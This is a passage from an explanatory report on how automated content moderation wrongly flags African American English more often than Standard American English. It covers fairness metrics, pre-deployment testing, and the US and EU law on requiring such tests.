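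The gap in false positive rates between the dialects shrinks from six percentage points to two. But the system is now three times as likely to flag a harmless post in AAE as one in SAE, up from twice as likely. Whether the disparity has improved depends on which measure the platform chose before the test.

A separate threshold of 80% for AAE equalises the rate of wrongful flags, but the system then misses more abuse in AAE than in SAE. If AAE had raised every score by the same amount, one adjustment to the threshold could have equalised both error rates. NSFW-T's errors roughly fit that pattern, so a higher threshold for AAE might remove much of its disparity. OpenAI's moderation service, which under-detected toxic AAE, would need a lower one.

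Separate thresholds also require software that identifies the dialect of every post. Its mistakes would deny some AAE speakers the higher threshold, and abusers could imitate AAE spellings to get it. Treating groups differently also raises a legal question.

A platform could instead raise the threshold only for the kinds of violation that its system over-flags. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested language models on posts from the social network Bluesky that human annotators had labeled unanimously. The models wrongly flagged about 4% to 9% of posts for rudeness. They wrongly flagged at most about 2% for intolerance or threats, but missed more of those violations than they did for rudeness.

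In the tweet datasets, AAE was associated mainly with labels for offence or abuse, not hate. A higher threshold for acting on posts that are only rude might therefore spare many harmless AAE posts without weakening protection against hate and threats.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform can also send posts with middling scores to human reviewers. In the example, it could automatically remove posts that score above 90% and have people read the 200 of the 2,200 posts that score between 70% and 90%. If the reviewers judged all 200 correctly, the platform would miss only 35 harmful posts, as with the lower threshold, and wrongly remove only 40 harmless ones, as with the higher threshold.

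Thirty of those 40 would still be in AAE, because human review of uncertain cases can't correct errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Reviewers also need to understand AAE, or at least know when a post is written in it. Otherwise, they may repeat the classifier's mistake.

Language models may offer a different way to identify difficult posts. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) compared how models and people chose which of two simulated posts moderators should deal with first. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took to decide. A platform could have people review the posts that a model reasons about at length, but a model that misreads AAE might reach the wrong answer quickly.

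### What platforms have reported

The repairs to labels and training described here come from research experiments, including the one at Google and Jigsaw. Meta has reported requiring higher confidence before removing content and using language models for a "second opinion" (quoted in Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Both changes resemble repairs in this section.

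Checking one model's decisions with a second model helps AAE speakers only if the second doesn't share the first one's bias. The 19 models Törnberg tested came from nine organisations, and nearly all of them erred in the same direction, so two models could easily make the same mistake. A human reviewer who speaks AAE would be a more independent check, but platforms have been cutting human review. Bernard notes that TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI.

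Outsiders can't easily tell what platforms have done to reduce the disparity. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching said that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use for moderation.

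## Should testing before deployment be required?

Most objections to testing a moderation system for dialect disparity before release concern what to measure or how often to repeat the test, and a platform can answer these by changing the test's design. None of the objections is a good reason for a platform not to know its error rates, but a few are serious arguments against a law requiring the test, especially one that also sets the result a system must reach.

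### The case for testing first

A disparity can affect millions of posts before complaints accumulate. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). In December 2024 the company removed millions of pieces of content a day, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. If a new system checked 10 million harmless AAE posts a day, and its false positive rate was one percentage point higher for AAE than for SAE, it would wrongly flag an extra 100,000 posts a day, or three million a month.

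The people who lose those posts can't show a disparity, because they would also need the similar SAE posts that the system let through. According to the Press Herald article, Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said that Facebook would routinely dismiss civil rights leaders' complaints about moderation as "anecdotal" and ask whether they had data. Only Facebook could have collected such data.

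Successful appeals don't necessarily stop the error. In January 2022 Meta removed a cartoon of Colombian police beating someone, because it matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of banned images. Another 215 users appealed removals of the same cartoon, and 98% of those appeals succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case. The cause was a single bad entry, which is much easier to find than a classifier's tendency to misread a dialect.

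Meta later began testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. This would probably have caught the cartoon. It would work less well for AAE, because users don't appeal if they don't know that a platform has limited their reach or if they have given up on appeals. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues more generally that correcting individual errors is not enough. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she urges lawmakers to look at the decisions platforms make upstream of any individual case, which would include the decision to release a system.

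Some corrections also come too late to be useful. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes, at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that the organisers couldn't get back into the account for several hours. Meta blamed security software that had detected an AI tool reading posts in bursts, so a dialect test would not have prevented this suspension. But a post about a protest or a vote can lose most of its value in an afternoon, whatever the reason for its removal.

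A large platform could easily afford the test. Comparing AAE and SAE on 3,200 posts, the sample size calculated earlier, would take 16,000 judgements if five people judged each post, as in Sap and colleagues' labelling experiment. At one minute per judgement and $50 an hour, the labels would cost about $13,000. Writing the posts and running the test would add to this, and testing a system that rarely flags anything would require a much larger sample. But even if the total reached $10 million, it would be less than 0.01% of the $135–145 billion that Meta expects to invest in 2026.

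### If abuse is more common in one dialect

A platform might flag more AAE posts because more of them break its rules. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity and toxic speech. Their comparison of 56 million unlabelled tweets depends on this assumption, and so does Ghimire's comparison of average toxicity scores.

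This objection defeats any test that compares only how often a system flags each dialect. It is much weaker against a comparison of false positive rates, which excludes harmful posts. Someone still has to decide which posts are harmful, though, and people who misread AAE will overestimate how much of it is abusive. Annotators labelled 71% of the AAE tweets in the mostly random dataset toxic, but that figure can't establish how common abuse in AAE is, because some of them may have misread the dialect.

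Harmless posts in the two dialects can also differ in how close they come to breaking a rule. Suppose joking insults appear in 10% of harmless AAE posts and 5% of harmless SAE posts, and a system wrongly flags one in five of these jokes in each dialect but no other harmless posts. Its false positive rates are 2% for AAE and 1% for SAE, even though it treats joking insults the same way in both. The platform still needs to address this disparity, because AAE speakers lose twice the share of their harmless posts, but the solution is to make the system better at recognising jokes.

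A paired test gives a system the same messages in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), so it can show whether the system flags AAE more often because of the dialect or because the AAE messages contain more abuse. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses a dataset called REAL-AAE, which pairs real AAE tweets with SAE versions. If a system flags only the AAE version of a message, and translation hasn't changed the meaning, different rates of abuse in the two dialects can't justify the result.

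Platform rules prohibit abuse, and writing in AAE does not break them. A system that used dialect as evidence of abuse would remove a person's harmless post because of what other people who write like her had posted, and few platforms would defend that as a policy. The same objection would apply if abuse really were more common in AAE, although ignoring dialect might then raise the system's overall error rate.

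### Equal precision against equal error rates

Even with perfect labels, a platform may be unable to make every measure of fairness equal across groups. Researchers have studied this conflict in software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for either race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

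For moderation, the same identity holds separately for each dialect:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of all posts in the dialect that are harmful.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful posts that the system catches, or 100% minus the miss rate.

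The formula follows from counting posts. Among *N* posts, *pN* are harmful, and the system correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones, so the number of wrongful flags is TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of harmless posts, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a system has 80% precision and catches 70% of harmful posts in each of two dialects, but 10% of posts are harmful in one dialect and 20% in the other. The table shows the results for 10,000 posts in each dialect.

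| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful posts caught | 700 | 1,400 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 175 | 350 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1.9% | 4.4% |

The false positive rate is more than twice as high in the second dialect, although the system has the same precision (the share of flags that are correct) in both and catches the same share of abuse. A release rule based on precision would pass this system, but one based on false positives might block it. All three measures can be equal across the dialects only if abuse is equally common in both or the system makes no mistakes.

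A platform could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each dialect, but precision would no longer be equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the threshold for the second group brings its error rates close to the first group's, with a false positive rate of 26.9% and a miss rate of 26.6%. This almost triples the second group's wrongful flags, and its precision, calculated from these rates and the base rate, falls from 68.5% to about 54%. In return, its members would be better protected from abuse, if the abuse is aimed at them.

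Some scholars argue against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races, so anyone who demands equal false positive rates by race has to say what to do about gender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that making predictions worse can lower a group's false positive rate, and that the rate is a poor guide to how well off the group is. In moderation, a tester could lower the measured rate for AAE by adding AAE posts about the weather to the test, which would not help AAE speakers.

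These are good reasons not to judge a system by its false positive rate alone. But the rate measures how likely the system is to flag a harmless post, which is what matters most to a person who posts nothing harmful. Precision is more useful to a reviewer deciding how much to trust a flag. As Chouldechova writes, fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so the platform has to choose which measure to prioritize and defend its choice.

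The identity also limits how much of the gap a platform can attribute to base rates. If precision and detection are equal, the ratio between two false positive rates equals the ratio between the values of *p*/(1 − *p*). When 1% of SAE posts are harmful, base rates could explain a fivefold gap only if 4.8% of AAE posts were harmful. A platform that offered this explanation would have to show, using labels from people who understand AAE, that abuse was nearly five times as common in that dialect. Base rates can't explain a gap in a paired test.

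### Dialect, race and privacy

A system can pass a dialect test and still treat Black users unfairly. Many of their posts contain no African American English (AAE), and a system that uses account histories might disadvantage them even on those posts. A platform therefore can't cite a pass as proof that its system is fair to Black users, and it has reason to test posts about racism separately. The dialect test is still worth running because wrongly flagging harmless AAE is a fault whoever wrote it.

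Privacy is a harder problem if the platform tests on its users' posts. It would have to infer the dialect of each post or the race of its author, and stored labels could be used to list people who are probably Black. Advertisers, governments or thieves might want such a list, and many of the labels would be wrong.

A test before release need not attach a label to any user's account, because the platform can pay AAE speakers to write posts, with their consent. A test by race can use posts from volunteers who state their own race, as one of Sap and colleagues' comparisons did. If the platform also wants a sample of live posts, it can remove the names, limit who sees the text and keep only the totals. Even with the names removed, a search for the exact words may lead back to the author.

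Some proposed fixes are more intrusive than the test. Using separate thresholds for each dialect requires the platform to classify the dialect of every post indefinitely. Someone who objects to that can still support measuring the disparity.

### One set of rules or race-conscious rules

In November 2026, Meta responded to criticism of its moderation by saying that all its users follow "the same set of rules", as Harrison Dupré reports. The company was denying bias by political affiliation or advocacy, but the principle also applies to race. Its advantages are that users can know the rules in advance and the platform doesn't have to guess who is speaking or rank groups by how much protection they deserve.

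Critics have accused Facebook of abandoning that principle. When it stopped automatically deleting posts expressing contempt for white people, men and Americans in 2020, it removed roughly 10,000 fewer posts a day. *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, objected that the change openly treated attacks on some groups differently from attacks on others.

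Thakur disagrees, arguing that identical treatment is unfair when society does not treat people identically, and that looking only for intentional racism misses most of the harm. He wants trust and safety experts, the people who design and run moderation, to develop race-conscious systems. Kreiss, Barrett and Reddi (2021), in *The Need for Race-Conscious Platform Policies to Protect Civic Life*, had earlier argued for race-conscious rules wherever platforms deal with institutional politics. Facebook's own research gives this side some support. In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews.

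The two sides disagree about what the rules should be, but a dialect test works under either side's rules. If a platform allows a message in SAE and removes the same message in AAE, it has failed to apply one set of rules to everyone. Meta's principle therefore supports the paired test, which checks whether the same message is treated alike in both dialects.

Reclaimed slurs are the exception, because the dispute is about the rule itself. If a platform banned a slur for everyone, removing a friendly greeting that contained it would be correct enforcement, but AAE speakers would be affected most. Testers should report such removals separately so that people can use the data to debate the policy. Thakur suggests avoiding the dispute through decentralised networks in which each community sets its own rules. Those communities would still need to know whether their software applied the rules accurately.

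### Fewer wrongful flags and more abuse

The easiest way to reduce wrongful flags is to flag fewer posts, which could expose Black users to more abuse. Meta cut back its automated enforcement in January 2025. In the first quarter of that year, it removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

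These totals don't show how many of the posts left up were harmless. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed the same. Bullying and harassment became more prevalent on Facebook. Meta attributes this increase largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how it labels samples. None of the figures is broken down by the group under attack, so outsiders can't tell whether Black users saw more abuse.

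If a testing requirement covered only false positives, a platform could improve its results by leaving abuse up. The requirement should therefore also cover how often the system misses abuse written in African American English and attacks on Black people.

Measuring both rates also shows how a platform trades one kind of error for the other. Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that moderation at this scale will always involve error, so platforms must choose which errors they prefer. In the earlier invented example, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% spared 140 harmless posts but let through 60 more harmful ones. Preferring the higher threshold would mean treating one missed harmful post as less serious than about 2.3 wrongful flags. That might be reasonable for rudeness and plainly wrong for death threats.

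### When test results stop being true

A test uses a fixed set of posts, while a live platform has images, conversations and users who change their spelling to avoid removal. Users' reports also affect which posts get reviewed, and people disproportionately flag posts describing racism. A classifier could therefore pass every test and still be part of a process that removes those posts too often.

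A platform can reduce this uncertainty by first running the new system on live posts without letting it act on them, then having people who know AAE check a sample of its decisions. Meta already compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, so it could add a breakdown by dialect to that step. A pass would still be weaker evidence than error rates after release, but a failure is more informative, because a system that can't handle clear, harmless AAE in a test is unlikely to do better with posts that are harder to read.

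Frequent changes are another problem. Meta reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025, although its rate of mistakes otherwise stayed consistent. Switching suppliers can matter just as much, because a result for one model doesn't carry over to another. ACSH's *From Town Square to Twitter Feed* reports that the seven models Fasching and Lelkes compared varied substantially in how they classified the same sentences.

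Most of the cost of a test comes from writing and labelling the posts, which the platform can reuse. When it changes the model or instructions, it only has to run the same posts through the system again. If it changes only the threshold and has kept the scores, it doesn't need to rerun the posts.

Better models may eventually make the disparity too small to matter, but better overall performance doesn't guarantee this. Some models already use context well, and OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost no harmless AAE in one paired test. However, the best emotion classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested still wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE tweets, and joy less often. Including the dialect in training made the results fairer without introducing major errors on other tweets. A platform has to test new models to know whether they treat the dialect fairly, though it could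 reasonably test less often if they keep passing.

### From voluntary testing to a legal duty

A person can think that every large platform should run these tests and still oppose a law requiring them. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for EFF, come close to this position. They recommend that companies regularly audit automated systems for bias, with particular attention to marginalised communities. They also cite the Santa Clara Principles, civil society standards under which companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. But they urge policymakers not to dictate technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

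Their warning applies most clearly to a law that requires equal error rates. To comply, a platform might have to change the thresholds that determine which speech stays up. Lawmakers would also have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. A law that only required platforms to measure and publish their error rates would leave those decisions to the platforms, although it would also raise free-speech questions.

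If testing is voluntary, companies have a reason to avoid it, because a test may reveal something embarrassing, while a company that doesn't test can keep asking its critics for data. Facebook employees said that managers stopped research into racial bias at Instagram after it produced an unwelcome result. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should mandate audits of AI moderation, based on four principles: independence, access, publicity and resources. Independence matters because a company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass.

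Brazil's 2026 presidential election shows how hard it is to get evidence after a system is deployed. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting his reach, and Meta blamed technical errors. Six days before the runoff, the electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. According to Wallace, the electoral prosecutor's office said that Meta had not fully complied with the court's rulings, including an order to explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. The prosecutors also argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Error rates measured before the campaign would have given the court something to compare with Meta's account, though they would not have settled the whole dispute.

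A badly designed mandate could also do harm. Testing that Meta could easily afford might cost too much for a small forum run by volunteers, so a law could exempt small sites and require companies that sell moderation services to test them at several thresholds. A rule that blocks every system with a large gap between dialects could keep a worse system in use. Suppose the old system wrongly flags 9% of harmless AAE posts and 7% of harmless SAE posts, and its replacement flags 6% and 2%. The gap doubles from two points to four, but the new system wrongly flags fewer posts in both dialects. If it misses no more abuse than the old one, the platform should release it and keep working to narrow the gap.

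The case for a legal duty is strongest for requiring large platforms to measure disparities between dialects and publish the results. It is much weaker for setting a fixed limit on those disparities. Even a duty to measure needs an exception for emergencies, since a platform facing a sudden wave of threats may have to change its filters within hours. It could run the test the following week.

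## What the law requires, permits and blocks

No federal law in the United States requires a platform to test its moderation system for dialect disparity. Federal law protects platforms' moderation decisions from most lawsuits, and the First Amendment may block a statute that dictates those decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such a test, because it makes the largest platforms assess whether their moderation discriminates, in some cases before they launch a change. But they only have to break down their software's accuracy by official language, so a single figure for English can combine the results for AAE and SAE.

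### Suing a platform over a disparity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the first obstacle for a US user who sues over a wrongful removal. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts and separately protects good-faith removal of material the platform considers objectionable. In *Divino v. Google*, LGBTQ video creators accused YouTube of censoring and demonetising their work. The judge held that Section 230 barred their claims under California's laws on discrimination and unfair business practices, according to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*. The same reasoning would probably bar a Black creator from using those laws to challenge a classifier that misread AAE.

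African American and Hispanic creators brought a similar case, *Newman v. Google*, in June 2020. They alleged that YouTube's algorithm restricted their videos but not similar ones by white users. Their First Amendment claim failed because the amendment restrains the government, and YouTube is a private company. They also sued under Section 1981, a federal civil rights law against racial discrimination in contracts. The court dismissed that claim because the creators had not pleaded facts showing that YouTube discriminated intentionally, according to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit*. They added details about a 2017 meeting between YouTube and creators, but the Northern District of California (2022) still found no plausible case of intent.

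Most claims about dialect would fail because plaintiffs would have to prove intent. A classifier that has learned to associate AAE spellings with abuse harms AAE speakers even if no one at the company wanted it to. A company that found the disparity in its own test and released the system anyway would be easier to accuse, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason not to test.

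The creators' last main argument relied on a statement YouTube added to its guidelines in the second half of 2021, that it applies them "to everyone equally", whatever a creator's background. In the final ruling, *Newman v. Google LLC* (Northern District of California, 2023), Judge Vince Chhabria treated this as an enforceable promise. He also found it plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. But he dismissed the case because the evidence did not come close to showing that it had discriminated against these creators.

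The creators had compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones. Large corporations, which the creators counted as white, had posted 26 of the 58. One restricted video, a Donald Trump makeup tutorial, joked about the Ku Klux Klan, which was enough to explain why YouTube had treated it differently from other Trump tutorials. A few comparisons of boxing and Halloween makeup videos were closer, but YouTube had restricted those videos before it made the promise. This was the creators' sixth attempt, and Chhabria did not allow another.

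A paired test would have removed the differences in content that undermined the comparison, but it might still not have shown that YouTube broke its promise. Chhabria read the promise as a ban on treating similar content differently because of characteristics such as race, not as a guarantee that the algorithm makes no mistakes. YouTube could reply that a classifier responds to spelling and vocabulary without any information about who typed them. The test would also have to cover the current system, since Chhabria gave little weight to YouTube's alleged admissions from 2017, when its algorithm may have been quite different.

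The law professor Eric Goldman thinks statistics alone should not be enough to support a claim of bias. In *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, he argues that without high barriers to such claims, any group could hire a statistician to find some category of content that a platform does not moderate perfectly equally. He adds that there is no baseline for comparison, because nobody knows what unbiased moderation would look like. This is a good objection to comparisons chosen after looking at the data, but it has less force against a paired test planned in advance, in which the SAE version of each message is the baseline. Goldman expected the creators to appeal, and he urged YouTube to delete its promise.

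### A law that sets the result

Legislators could avoid these obstacles by passing a new law, but the First Amendment limits what it could contain. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted moderation by large platforms. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis without finally deciding whether either law was valid. But it explained that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices a platform makes when it uses its own standards to decide what appears in a main feed such as Facebook's. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of speech.

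If a state banned any moderation system with a higher false positive rate for AAE than for SAE, it would, like Texas, be changing which posts appear in order to help speakers it thinks platforms treat unfairly. The state could answer that misreading AAE is not an editorial choice. When software removes a message that the platform's rules allow, correcting the error only carries out the platform's own policy.

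The platform would probably reply that it also chooses how many errors to accept when it sets its threshold. That reply is persuasive for errors in general, but less so when the same message stays up in SAE and comes down in AAE, since no platform has published a policy of treating the two differently. No court has yet ruled on a law of this kind.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered how automation complicates the question in a separate opinion in *Moody*, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy. If people decide to exclude a particular message and write an algorithm to find it, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that simply asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, because a person may not have made the expressive choice. Her doubt matters more now that language models have taken over much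 of Meta's review work, though a model that applies a detailed written policy is closer to her first example than to her second.

In *Moody*, the Court also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards. Not every business that carries other people's speech gets the same protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court once let a state require a shopping centre to admit students handing out pamphlets. A company that sells moderation software to websites curates no feed of its own, so a testing rule for such companies might be easier to defend than one for social media platforms.

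### A law that requires only a report

A state could instead require platforms only to measure and publish their error rates. Courts are more tolerant of some disclosure laws. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If the required statement is not commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

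California's experience shows how much the wording matters. Its law AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech or racism, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. Companies that left something out faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law in court.

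Judge Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these provisions were probably unconstitutional. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company that says what it counts as hate speech is expressing an opinion on a contentious subject. California settled, and a 2025 court order permanently blocked the provisions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

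Two passages in the ruling are more encouraging for a dialect test. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to describe how their automated systems enforce the rules and when people review the results. That duty was not among the provisions blocked in 2025. Smith also gave an example of a less intrusive law, suggesting a state might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. AAE speakers could use such a sample to look for wrongful removals, but to calculate a false positive rate they would also need harmless posts that stayed up. The court declined to say whether such a law would be constitutional.

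The surviving provisions of AB 587 do not require companies to report error rates, by dialect or otherwise. Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, doubts that these provisions will benefit anyone, because companies will water down their disclosures and could still challenge the law if the state tried to enforce it.

Another California case is a closer parallel to a required dialect test. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code required platforms to assess and report on the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement in August 2024, according to the think tank AEI. A dialect test would only require a company to count how often its software misapplied the company's rules, whereas those reports required it to judge which lawful speech could harm children. A company could still object that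 people disagree about which posts are harmless, so the error rate is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

Judges in New York have been more willing to uphold reporting laws. The state's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires major social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, racism and several other categories, much as AB 587 did. X challenged this law too, but Judge John Cronan dismissed the case in August 2026. He ruled that the law only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings" (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation*, 2026). His decision does not bind courts elsewhere and is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's.

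A second New York law, on "hateful conduct", requires social media networks to publish a policy and give users a way to complain. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the law would survive under *Zauderer* if a platform could comply without adopting the state's definition of hateful conduct, and would fail otherwise. New York's highest court then read the law narrowly, allowing platforms to comply without adopting that definition. Mann and Polster (2026), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, expect the Second Circuit to let the law take effect.

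Neither New York law requires a dialect test, and running one would not satisfy either law. But the rulings suggest how to draft a law that would require one. The safest version would require error rates across all removals, measured against each platform's own rules, without naming hate speech or racism as categories. The comparison between AAE and SAE could still be challenged, because the legislature would be choosing which speakers to compare. Letting each platform choose which of its users' dialects to compare would reduce that risk but would also let a platform leave out AAE.

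### Disparate impact under the Trump administration

In US law, a rule that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. That concept describes dialect disparity much better than intentional discrimination does. But federal disparate-impact law mainly covers fields such as employment and housing, and it has never clearly applied to how a social media company treats users' posts.

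President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), every agency must give low priority to enforcing laws that include it. The Attorney General must also repeal or amend regulations that apply it to racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The order also requires her to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws that impose such liability, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes.

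An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and this one places no duty on private platforms. Meta may still test its systems by dialect or race and correct any bias it finds. The order matters more for the agencies that might have required Meta to do so. *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, lists the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the agencies affected.

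The FTC can act against unfair business practices without proving racist intent. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, especially in areas with many Black or Asian residents. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. A future FTC could try the same argument against a platform's moderation system, but the platform would have First Amendment and Section 230 defences that Rite Aid lacked.

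The Supreme Court has moved in a similar direction on race. In April 2026, it held in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Louisiana acted unconstitutionally when it drew a second majority-minority congressional district to comply with the Voting Rights Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the ruling significantly narrowed when voters can challenge a map for diluting a racial group's votes. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent, which Thakur quotes, that challengers would now have to show a race-based motive as well as dilution.

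*Callais* is about election maps and has no direct effect on moderation, but it suggests that the justices would be sceptical of a law that inferred discrimination from unequal results, and even more sceptical of one that ordered platforms to treat users differently by race. A law that only required platforms to compare the same message in two dialects would be less open to challenge, since it would classify texts rather than people and would not change how anyone is treated.

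A platform that voluntarily set a separate threshold for AAE would run some legal risk. Section 1981 also protects white people, so a white user could claim that the platform had given Black users more lenient rules. The claim would be difficult to win because the user would have to prove that the platform was using dialect as a substitute for race, and the platform could invoke Section 230, which has no exception for civil rights claims.

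### State AI laws and bills in Congress

Colorado passed the best-known state law on discrimination by AI in 2024. As enacted, it required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unlawful differences in impact by race. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

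Removing a post is not on that list. A creator who lost income along with an account could argue that the platform had denied her an employment opportunity, but a social media account is not normally a job. The 2024 law therefore does not require platforms to test moderation systems on dialects, unless lawmakers add moderation to the list. The federal government opposes even laws this narrow. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

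Senator Ed Markey and Representative Doris Matsui introduced the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023. It would have banned online platforms from using algorithms that discriminate by race and required them to publish yearly reports on their moderation. A dialect test would have been a natural way for a platform to check that it was complying, but Congress did not pass the bill.

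Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, reintroduced in December 2025, would require independent evaluation of some algorithms before deployment. Dialect testing should also happen before deployment, but the bill focuses on decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the Congress that follows the November 2026 elections. A bill that imposed liability for disparate impact would contradict Trump's order, so its supporters would probably need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. A bill that only required reporting of error rates would have a better chance of becoming law and would be easier to defend in court.

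### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The table lists the duties most relevant to dialect.

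| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Where a dialect test fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Online services other than small firms | Report yearly on automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error | Not required, since one overall rate is enough |
| 42 | Very large services | Break those indicators down by official EU language | Not required, since English counts as one language |
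| 34 | Very large services | Assess systemic risks yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Not named, but would be direct evidence |
| 35 | Very large services | Take reasonable and effective steps against those risks, such as testing and adapting algorithms | One possible step |
| 37 | Very large services | Pay for a yearly independent audit | An auditor could ask for the results |
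| 40 | Very large services | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Researchers could run a test themselves |

Article 34 is the strongest basis for a test. A platform must assess risks including harm to freedom of expression and to the right to non-discrimination, and must consider how its moderation systems contribute to them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by language as well as by race, so a dialect speaker might not have to show that the dialect is a proxy for race. The Commission could argue that a platform can't properly assess the risk of discrimination without measuring error rates by dialect.

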